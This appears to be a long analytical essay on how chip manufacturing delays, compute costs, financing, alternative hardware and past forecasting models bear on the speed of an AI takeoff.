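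They also expect AI to take over these jobs later than software research. Chip researchers often learn their skills through apprenticeship, which leaves little written data for AI to learn from. Their tasks are more varied than those of AI researchers, and they must test many of their ideas in the physical world. The production loop also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

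Amdahl's law, which limited the benefit of a faster chip, also limits how much AI could shorten the wait by speeding up research. Suppose a new process takes six years, including two and a half to build the factory and one and a half to bring it to full output, and the steps run one after another. Even if AI did all the earlier research instantly, the process would still take four years to arrive, so the loop would be only 1.5 times as fast. To cut the wait to one year, AI would also have to make construction and the ramp to full output four times as fast.

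The real saving could be larger. Bringing a factory to full output involves finding out why some chips fail, and AI could help with that. Manufacturers can also convert old equipment instead of building from nothing, as TSMC is doing with tools from its 5-nanometre process to make more 3-nanometre chips.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why the slowest steps might not determine the overall speed. First, AI will take over the fastest loops before the others, and that progress should help it shorten the rest. In one of their scenarios, a software explosion improves effective compute by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI cuts hardware delays so much that the chip loops start out fast. Second, they think the slowest research, such as basic materials science, contributes only a small part of the progress in chips.

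The second reason is weaker than the first because they count ASML's research among the larger contributors, and ASML spent 22 years on its most important machine. The first reason is plausible, but the delays wouldn't fall much until AI was far beyond human level. Such an AI could shorten the later part of a takeoff, but it would arrive too late to speed up the beginning.

Davidson and colleagues point to fruit flies as evidence of how short the delays could eventually become. A fly grows from egg to adult in about a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so the number of fly brains can double in days. This proves that a physical system can copy a computing device quickly. It is much weaker evidence about chips, because nobody can load new software into a fly's brain, and a device that runs any program may take longer to make. Davidson and colleagues conclude only that effective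 compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years.

### What AI has done for chip design so far

Chip design is the part of the hardware loops most like software work, and Google has used AI for it for several years. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* a system later named AlphaChip, which decides where to put a chip's large blocks. It places one block at a time and learns by trial and error, earning higher rewards for layouts with short wires and little crowding. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those engineers took months to make.

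The result led to a long dispute. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that an older optimisation technique and a commercial tool usually did better. Igor Markov, who works for the design software company Synopsys, argued that the original paper left out information that others needed to check it. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on other chips, a central part of the method, and had used much less computing power.

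Google has kept using AlphaChip for several generations of its TPU chips. It reported that for one of them, Trillium, the wires in the blocks AlphaChip laid out were about 6% shorter than in its engineers' versions. Google probably wouldn't keep using a tool that made its chips worse, but this doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. Layout is also only one step among many, so even if Google is right on every point, saving a few months on it would shorten chip design but not the time it takes to build a factory.

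AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, worked on both chips and software. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the new circuit was correct. However, ordinary design tools made the same improvement at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve's change added little to the chip.

AlphaEvolve's software result was more useful. The system made an important matrix multiplication program 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this was a complete feedback loop, though a weak one. A 1% gain every three months would compound to only 22% in five years. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so both examples probably understate what AI could now do for a chip designer. But neither is evidence that AI can shorten the work that follows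 a design, which seems to account for most of the wait for a new process.

### Joining hardware and software research

Hardware research could still matter a great deal, even if it is slow, because two feedback loops that are too weak separately can be strong enough together. Suppose that r, the returns to research effort, is 0.8 for AI software, so a software explosion fades. Suppose also that doubling all the research ever done on chips gives 0.5 doublings of computing power for the same money, which is also too little to keep the process going. If AI does both kinds of research, the gains multiply, so their doublings add:

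0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3

Each doubling of total research now gives more than one doubling of AI labour, so progress accelerates. The hardware figure is deliberately low. Davidson's 2023 estimate, based on past spending, was about five doublings, though it counted equipment and materials as well as researchers' work.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better chips help software and better software helps chips. Growth also pays for more research and more computing power. If the technical and economic feedback together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, growth accelerates towards infinity.

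Whether this happens depends on labour's share of income, how fast returns to research diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI can do in each sector. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is only 13%. Automating 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate, so the effect rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold.

In this model, returns to research have historically diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research therefore does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods and services. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

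The 13% threshold rests on the generous assumption that plentiful AI labour in some tasks can make up for slower progress in the tasks that people still do. If it can't, those tasks become bottlenecks, so each extra AI worker adds less and growth gradually slows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that AI can still produce explosive growth if it takes over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy only slightly above the threshold might need many decades to take off. Tadepalli also objects that the model treats AI labour as abundant and so ignores how much work each chip can do.

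Delays are a bigger problem for the six-year figure. By Ord's theorem, a model can reach infinity only if at least one of its feedback loops has no minimum delay. Real hardware loops have delays. TSMC takes about six years to bring one new process from development to high volume, so at today's speeds the feedback through new processes would complete about one round before the model's singularity. New chip designs for existing factories could go through two or three rounds, and leading AI models, at three months each, could go through as many as 24. If growth accelerated within six years, most of the early acceleration would have to come from software and from better designs for existing factories. New manufacturing processes could contribute much more than one round only if AI had already learned to build and run factories far faster than people do.

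## What brute-force scaling costs, and who pays for alternatives

A takeoff that begins within the next few years will run mostly on hardware that companies are buying today, and they are spending nearly all of their money on more of the existing kind of chip. This strategy, called brute-force scaling, is expensive enough to limit how fast developers can add compute and to give them a reason to look for cheaper alternatives.

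### The bill in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are on course for about $745 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). Data centres account for most of the recent growth in this spending, but some of the total pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in commitments by the four companies and Oracle, according to IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, a Chinese news story from October 2026. The total consists of $1.3 trillion in future lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. It is hard to compare with a yearly budget because some leases run for 30 years and some of the money is for consumer gadgets and content licences. Much of it doesn't yet appear on balance sheets. Axios'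 *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that found $1.1 trillion of data centre leases that had not begun.

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from companies like these. Anthropic's finances are public because it has filed to sell shares. Its president, Daniela Amodei, says training costs are pushing AI companies to do this (PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026)). In its November filing, Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within a year (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). About $448 billion is due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026).

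That averages about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it would have to grow by more than half to match the commitments. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter alone, but such growth may not last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it was already slowing.

### What one training run costs

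A single training run costs much less than these totals might suggest. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The estimates charge each run only for the part of the hardware's useful life that it takes up. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and keeps them for four years. A three-month run uses a sixteenth of their life, so it costs

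100,000 × $30,000 ÷ 16 ≈ $190 million

plus electricity and the rest of the equipment. The developer still had to find $3 billion for the chips, unless someone else was willing to buy them and rent them out.

Most research compute goes on other work, such as testing ideas, making training data and training models that never come out. To find out whether OpenAI's split in 2024 was unusual, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with two Chinese companies that had published accounts before selling shares:

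| Company | Research compute budget | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 10% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 23% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12% |

The shares for the Chinese companies are rough, because Denain and Wu had to estimate how efficiently each one used its chips. But the pattern suggests that developing a leading model costs much more than its training run.

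Anthropic also spends more on compute for research than for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill went on serving paying customers, and at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. A developer that wanted to put more AI researchers to work could therefore take some compute from other research before turning customers away.

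### How revenue and lenders limit the pace

Developers have to order compute before they know how much they will earn. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the third quarter, demand exceeded its capacity, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price. Developers also risk ordering more than they can sell. Rubio-Licht notes that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use, and many of them have made no long-term commitment.

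Lenders have been willing to take some of this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a project that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. The largest part works like this:

1. Investors agree to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. That company buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
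3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can claim the racks, and the chip company Broadcom covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Broadcom does this because it profits when more TPUs go into use. Most of the debt it supports pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without its support pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference, because the lenders without it also have to wait until the others have recovered their money.

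Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for the next year or two, but it depends on companies like Broadcom and Google staying richer and more financially stable than the developers they support. The Next Web (2026) cites estimates that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow is growing 23%. Spending was on course to exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for two years after that, spending would be nearly twice operating cash flow, and the companies would have to cover the gap by borrowing, selling shares or persuading customers to pay in advance.

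The size of the economy sets a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI capital spending in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI has been increasing its compute fourfold a year, faster than the world total, which is possible because it is taking a larger share. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.

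After that, they could grow only as fast as total production. With price-performance improving 49% a year, fourfold growth in compute needs spending to grow by a factor of

4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7

every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, the industry would have to spend $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of everything the world now produces. Epoch AI doubts this is possible unless AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

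A device that made compute ten times cheaper would delay this limit by only a little over two years, because spending that grows 2.7-fold a year would use up the saving in that time. The delay would be small in a takeoff lasting decades, but it could give a developer most of the time needed for a three-year takeoff.

### Why the money goes to existing chips

The TPU deal suggests one reason makers of new kinds of computer have trouble raising large sums. Lenders can estimate what TPU racks will earn and what they would resell for. An optical computer with no sales record would be poor collateral, so its maker has to rely on investors who want a much higher return. A developer also can't fill a 2027 order with a chip that might ship in 2028.

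Neural networks spent decades losing what Sara Hooker called the hardware lottery, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software. Researchers had worked out the main training methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers could do similar work with a few Nvidia graphics chips sold for video games.

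The chips that made neural networks practical now make it harder to try very different designs. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. They need operations that GPUs and TPUs perform poorly, so researchers have trouble testing them at a useful size. Meanwhile, developers choose models that run well on GPUs and buy more GPUs to run them, and chip designers improve the next GPUs for those models.

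Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth described a similar cycle for ordinary processors in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). More buyers meant more money for better processors, which brought in more buyers. By their figures, performance per dollar improved 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. As progress slowed, buyers with the most valuable computing jobs moved to specialized chips. Their money no longer went toward improving ordinary processors, which slowed progress for everyone else.

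AI has gained from this so far, but the same reasoning also applies to anyone trying to replace its special chips. Suppose a new device is ten times as cost-effective as today's best chip but takes five years to reach the market. If ordinary chips improve 49% a year in the meantime, its advantage shrinks to

10 ÷ 1.49^5 ≈ 1.4

If GPUs improved by 8% a year, a new substrate would still be nearly seven times as good. Investors therefore have much more reason to back one if Dettmers is right that GPUs have almost stopped improving. His argument for a slow takeoff also implies that someone will pay for alternatives, though they might arrive too late to prevent the slowdown.

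The cost of building factories adds to the advantage of existing technology. Thompson and Spanuth report that the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from about 25 in the early 2000s to three, because each generation of factories cost more and only the largest producers could afford them. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is at least $60 billion, far more than any start-up could spend. In practice, developers of a new device have to use existing factories or find a customer rich enough to pay for a new one.

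Money already spent on data centres also slows the switch to cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Over five years, scrapping working chips would save the owner money only if a replacement with the same computing power cost less than $4.5 billion, including its own running costs. That is about an eighth of the original price. An owner who couldn't get more electricity might replace the chips sooner, to fit more computing into the same supply. Contracts slow the switch further. Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80% of an earlier $518 billion in commitments, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026).

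Buyers have some freedom to switch chips. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so it has managed to adapt its software several times. Financial ties don't seem to prevent this, since Anthropic went on using rivals' chips after Nvidia agreed to invest in it. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* cites PitchBook's finding that Nvidia has backed nearly a third of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that are worth over $1 billion. But all four companies' chips are digital silicon, made by TSMC and specialised for multiplying matrices. Moving between them is much easier than moving to a device that needs different models, so competition among them is only weak evidence that a new substrate could enter the market.

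### What a cheaper device would be worth

Against all this, the larger the bill, the more a developer gains from cutting it. Suppose the industry spends $500 billion a year on compute, and a project has a 2% chance of reducing that by 30%. On average, the project is worth

$500 billion × 0.30 × 0.02 = $3 billion a year

If spending doubles, the value of the project doubles too, even though the device hasn't improved. Spending that grows 70% a year doubles in about 16 months, so brute-force scaling keeps raising the reward for replacing it.

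The 30% saving has to be measured against the chips on sale when the device arrives, because ordinary chips, improving at 49% a year, achieve the same saving in about 11 months. It also has to apply to the whole bill. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning a large data centre, so a developer would have to halve the cost of servers to save 30% overall. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, so even a free processor would leave most of that cost in place if it needed the same memory.

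Investors have put in less than the $3 billion a year might suggest. In the twelve months from February 2025, five start-ups working on unusual AI chips announced these funding rounds:

| Start-up | Technology | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCharge AI | analogue, in memory | February 2025 | over $100 million |
| Q.ANT | optical | July 2025 | €62 million |
| Unconventional AI | analogue and brain-inspired | December 2025 | $475 million |
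| Mythic | analogue, in memory | December 2025 | $125 million |
| Neurophos | optical | January 2026 | $110 million |

Together they raised about $880 million. More than half went to Unconventional AI, which had not yet made a product. The list isn't complete, but even several times that total would be less than 1% of what the four largest spenders are investing in 2026.

This doesn't prove that investors are neglecting a bargain. The $3 billion is what the whole industry would save on average each year after the device arrived, whereas investors have to pay now. Suppose the device takes seven years to develop, its advantage lasts for the next five, and investors want a 15% annual return. The right to $1 in each of those five years is then worth about $1.26 today, so the full saving is worth

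$3 billion × 1.26 ≈ $3.8 billion

The maker would have to share it with customers to win them over. If the maker kept a quarter, the project would be worth about $950 million, close to what the five start-ups raised. I chose the inputs for illustration, so the match is a coincidence, but the example shows that modest funding can be reasonable.

A cloud company that developed the device for its own data centres would keep all the money it saved, so it has more reason than a start-up's investors to fund projects that are unlikely to succeed.

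Investors more readily fund technologies that improve existing systems without replacing them. Celestial AI, which uses light only to connect ordinary chips, raised $250 million in March 2025, and the chip company Marvell agreed in December to buy it for at least $3.25 billion. Quantum computing has also attracted large sums, including $1 billion for PsiQuantum in September 2025, but its backers hope to use it mainly for work such as chemistry, not to make language models cheaper.

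### China's additional motive

American export controls keep Chinese companies from freely buying the best AI chips, so a Chinese chip can be worth developing even if it is worse than Nvidia's. Suppose the chips a Chinese developer can get offer a third of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's best. Few American companies would buy an optical chip that offered 30% less performance per dollar than Nvidia's, but it would give the Chinese developer about twice the performance per dollar of anything else it could buy.

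Optical components are also much larger than modern transistors, so factories can make them without the most advanced lithography machines, which China cannot import, though the electronics around them would still benefit from better factories.

In June 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the start-up Lightelligence opened a laboratory for optical computing. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes it as China's first and as a strategic way round the US restrictions. Lightelligence's shares had risen about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April. The rise reflects demand for the shares more than confidence in optical AI, particularly as the company also sells optical connections.

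China has less AI revenue to spend on such projects. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The state can make up some of the difference, and it may accept a commercial loss to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. But avoiding that dependence is also a reason to back ordinary Chinese chips, which can run existing models with far fewer changes. Export controls raise the chance of a Chinese breakthrough in new substrates, but not enough to make one likely.

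### Who would have the compute

A takeoff that depends on brute-force scaling would be hard to hide, because gigawatt data centres are visible from space and their owners need power connections, permits and loans. It would also begin in few places, because only a handful of developers can pay for that much compute. Epoch AI (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division as the leaders in compute in late 2025, and puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion.

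Outsiders can count data centers, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides how much computing power goes to research and how much to customers, and a developer could move its chips to AI research without changing anything a satellite can see. A software-driven intelligence explosion on existing chips could therefore be expensive to prepare for and hard to notice once it began.

High costs also protect the top developers' lead more than they keep older abilities from spreading, because followers can skip many of the failed experiments. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to help train its own models. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect if it had less to discover for itself, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. The accounts are therefore weak evidence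 that imitation is cheap.

A device that made compute much cheaper would change who could afford powerful AI, but the effect would depend on who could buy it. If everyone could, it would spread dangerous or useful abilities without closing the gap between rich and poor developers. For example, if compute became ten times cheaper, a small group with $100 million could buy what costs $1 billion today, perhaps enough to train a model that was previously out of reach. A large developer with $50 billion could buy what costs $500 billion today, so it would still have 500 times as much compute.

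If only one company has the device, $5 billion buys it as much compute as $50 billion buys a rival, and the takeoff could start with a developer that nobody was watching closely. This advantage might not last. The owner would need factories to mass-produce the device, and a rival might offer more for the first few years of output, or for the whole company, than the owner could earn by using the device itself. A government that wanted a military advantage might forbid the sale.

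### Would an AI build its own hardware?

In *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that an AI would usually do better to earn money and buy hardware from others than to invent its own computers in secret, as happens in some takeoff stories.

He assumes that 30,000 researchers are improving AI at about the pace of Moore's law, so each researcher adds 0.002% of the current level per year. A single human-level AI that worked only on itself would improve at that negligible rate. If it worked as an accountant and spent its wages on new computers, it would benefit from the whole industry's work. An AI that was good at designing hardware should sell its designs and buy software.

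The AI could in principle improve enough to outdo the industry alone. Hall answers that its competitors would improve too, since chip companies would also use AI: "You may improve your chip-building ability — but so will Intel". An AI that refused to trade would fall steadily further behind.

This is a strong argument about one AI in a large market, but the first human-level AI probably won't be a single worker. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer could run about 20 million AI researchers, hundreds of times Hall's 30,000. If no rival had anything similar, the developer could supply most of the world's research itself, and trade would add much less to what it could do alone. Trade also requires a willing seller. Export controls have taken that option away from many Chinese companies, and some are now developing substitutes, much as Hall's reasoning would predict.

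Even a very capable AI would have reasons to buy the parts that take longest to reproduce. Google designs its own TPUs but pays TSMC to make them. An AI developer with millions of digital researchers might do much more of its own design work but still buy from the same factories. Its stock of hardware would then grow only as fast as those factories could deliver, and its suppliers would know how much it was ordering.

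## How much weight a forecaster should give a hardware argument

Since at least the 1980s, people have used hardware trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and enough time has passed to check some of those predictions.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 |
| Hans Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil | about 2000 | late 2020s |
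| Shane Legg | about 2000 | late 2020s |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | about 2050 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | about 2040 |

The dates don't all refer to the same event. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, meant superhuman intelligence, while Cotra meant AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Most of the other dates come from a review of earlier forecasts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group thinks those forecasts have a surprisingly good record, at least compared with what most people were probably saying at the time.

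These forecasts are weaker evidence about hardware. Moravec moved his date by thirty years within eleven years, so the hardware trend left a lot of room for judgement. Kurzweil's date still looks reasonable, but the cheap hardware he expected is late. He thought that in the early 2020s $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has, but by late 2025 it bought only about a hundredth of that much. AI advanced anyway because developers spent billions of dollars on each generation of models, which wasn't part of the argument.

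Vinge also relied largely on the hardware trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "singularity" for the runaway change that superhuman intelligence would bring, and wrote: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That period has not ended yet. He was right to add that developing the software would probably involve many false starts.

Vinge also described what we would see if the singularity weren't coming. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most people thought, chip design would become too complex to automate before computers caught up, and hardware would level off in the early 2000s. Something like this happened around 2005, when ordinary processors stopped getting much faster, though not because of complexity. A forecaster using Vinge's test would have given up on the singularity a few years before researchers moved neural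 networks to graphics chips.

Pessimists have made similar mistakes. In 2022 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argued that training compute couldn't keep growing at its recent rate for long, and that a slowdown might already have begun. It cited the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips, among other reasons. Both were real problems, but companies were willing to pay far more, so training compute has continued to grow about fivefold a year.

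### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the most detailed forecast of this kind. It is usually called "biological anchors" because it uses comparisons with living things to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. One anchor is the computing a human brain does in its first thirty years, about 10^24 operations. Others are estimates of how much training a neural network about as powerful as the brain would need, depending on whether it must learn to plan over seconds or over years. The largest is the computing done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history.

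Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them. She then projected how much effective compute a developer could afford each year, based on the price of computing, the most anyone would spend, and the efficiency of algorithms. Transformative AI becomes likely when a developer can afford the effective compute it requires.

Scott Alexander compared Cotra's report with events in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. Cotra was about right on spending and the price of computing, and so more or less predicted the data centre boom. Her big mistake was in software, where she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. They actually improved by about 200% a year.

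Cotra based the 30% mainly on a study of how much compute it took each year to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

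Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. (The update of Davidson's model puts his original figure lower, at about 2.5-fold.) Over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the difference is large:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole report was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that Moore's law didn't end up mattering very much, and a rough calculation supports him. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If chip price-performance improved by 49% a year, it would account for only about a factor of eleven of that growth. If price-performance had stayed at its 2020 level and budgets had grown as fast as they did, training compute would be about a year and a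 half behind its current level.

Nostalgebraist was right about the more general point that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that it treated important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single numbers. Using a range for each would have widened the forecast and given early dates more weight.

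In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report by arguing that its anchors are better suited to bounding the date of AI's arrival than to pinpointing it. They can show that some amount of compute would probably be enough, and roughly when developers could afford it, even if AI arrives earlier by another route.

### How much compute does human-level AI need?

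The bounds are very wide. Alexander puts the evolutionary anchor at 10^45 operations, 21 orders of magnitude above the human lifetime anchor. Training compute growing fivefold a year would take thirty years to cross that range. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor, so current methods must learn much less efficiently than people do. *GATE* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's economic model of automation, gives Davidson's central estimate for human-level AI as 10^36 operations.

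Estimates of the computing power needed to run a finished AI also differ more than a thousandfold. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that 10^14 operations a second should be more than enough. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI as good at inventing science as John von Neumann, after people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 operations a second, even though, as Byrnes notes, it was for a much less capable AI. Yudkowsky went further and said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually fit human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995, though they might need a hundred or a thousand years to work out how.

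Byrnes and the Metaculus forecasters differ by a factor of 3,000 on how much compute is enough, which equals about twenty years of improvement in price-performance at 49% a year. The improvement from a new chip that is three times as good is small compared with this disagreement. The chip is still worth considering, because its effect on a forecast doesn't depend on knowing exactly how much compute is enough. But nobody knows enough to derive a precise date from a hardware trend and a guess about the brain.

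### What current models assume about hardware

The AI Futures Project now bases its forecasts on AI's time horizon rather than on the brain. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI can complete with a given reliability. The group's 2025 model extrapolates this measure to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers.

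The growth of computing power is a fixed input to this model, so AI progress doesn't change it. The model also includes no new substrate and no AI that designs or manufactures chips, so Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts the results by hand. He raised the chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years from 43% to 60%, but raised the chance of it following within one year only from 26% to 30%. His main reasons were that AI could speed up chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and that researchers could switch to ideas that need less compute. The larger adjustment at three years fits what is known about hardware delays.

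The group's revisions give some idea of how sensitive the date is to each assumption. Relative to its AI 2027 model, assuming slower growth in computing power and staff delayed superhuman coding by about a year, counting the compute needed for experiments delayed it by another year, and assuming less help from AI before that point delayed it by two. In a separate test, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, assumed that time horizons would grow at a steady exponential rate instead of accelerating, and his date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Changing the shape of one benchmark trend therefore moved the date several times as much as assuming slower growth in computing power and staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

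The model's results also conflict with Shulman and Sandberg's view that late takeoffs would be sharper because more hardware would already be available. In the model, early takeoffs tend to be faster, partly because computing power grows more slowly in later decades. Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right about this, and part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast for the reason Shulman and Sandberg gave.

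*GATE* models hardware in more detail. Companies can invest in chip research, but the improvements apply only to newly bought chips. Price-performance starts at 10^18 operations a year per dollar and can rise to 10^23, a ceiling the modellers derived from Ho and colleagues' estimate of the limits of silicon. That ceiling is probably about ten times too high to compare fairly with the starting value, because it assumes 4-bit arithmetic while the starting value assumes 16-bit. It also counts only the cost of energy. Users can set the ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 to test both objections.

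A user could represent a new substrate by raising the model's ceiling on price-performance, but this would make little difference to early dates. With its median settings, the model predicts human-level AI in 2034. If price-performance grew 49% a year from 2025, it would have risen about 36-fold by then, well short of the thousandfold increase that even the lowest ceiling allows. More spending would also have a limited effect in the model, where ten times as much spending on hardware research makes price-performance grow only about 1.4 times as fast.

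Compute has a much larger effect in the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments that need compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the doubling time would rise to about fourteen months. The assumption rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion, so the result is close to an upper bound on how much hardware could matter.

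They found some support for their model in Llama and Qwen, two families of models that use different algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both. This helps to show that larger training runs produce more capable models. It is much weaker evidence that more researchers, or cleverer ones, couldn't find better algorithms using the same chips.

None of these models depends on a new substrate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects existing trends in compute, investment and energy to continue through 2030, and lists chip or power shortages among the most credible reasons they might not. Cotra's model leaves more room for new devices, since it has price-performance doubling every two and a half years until it has improved by six orders of magnitude, and does not specify what kind of machine would achieve this.

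### Five questions to ask

A forecaster who hears about a promising chip, or about a coming shortage, can ask five questions before changing a date.

1. Which quantity does it change? It might be the stock of compute in place, the growth of that stock, the delay in each round of improvement, the physical ceiling, or the cost of running one AI worker. News about the ultimate limits of silicon, for instance, changes only the ceiling, and so has little bearing on the first years of a takeoff.
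2. How large is the gain for a whole system? The figure should cover memory, data conversion and everything else needed to run a complete model, and the comparison should be with the ordinary chips on sale when the device arrives.
3. When would it exist in volume? A laboratory demonstration can come many years before the first hundred thousand units, and some devices never get that far.
4. Will that quantity be limiting progress at the time? Cheaper chips help a developer who is short of money more than one who is waiting for a power connection.
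5. Does the existing trend already include such advances? Past growth in price-performance came from new number formats, new kinds of memory and specialised circuits. Adding the next improvement of this sort on top of the trend would count it twice.

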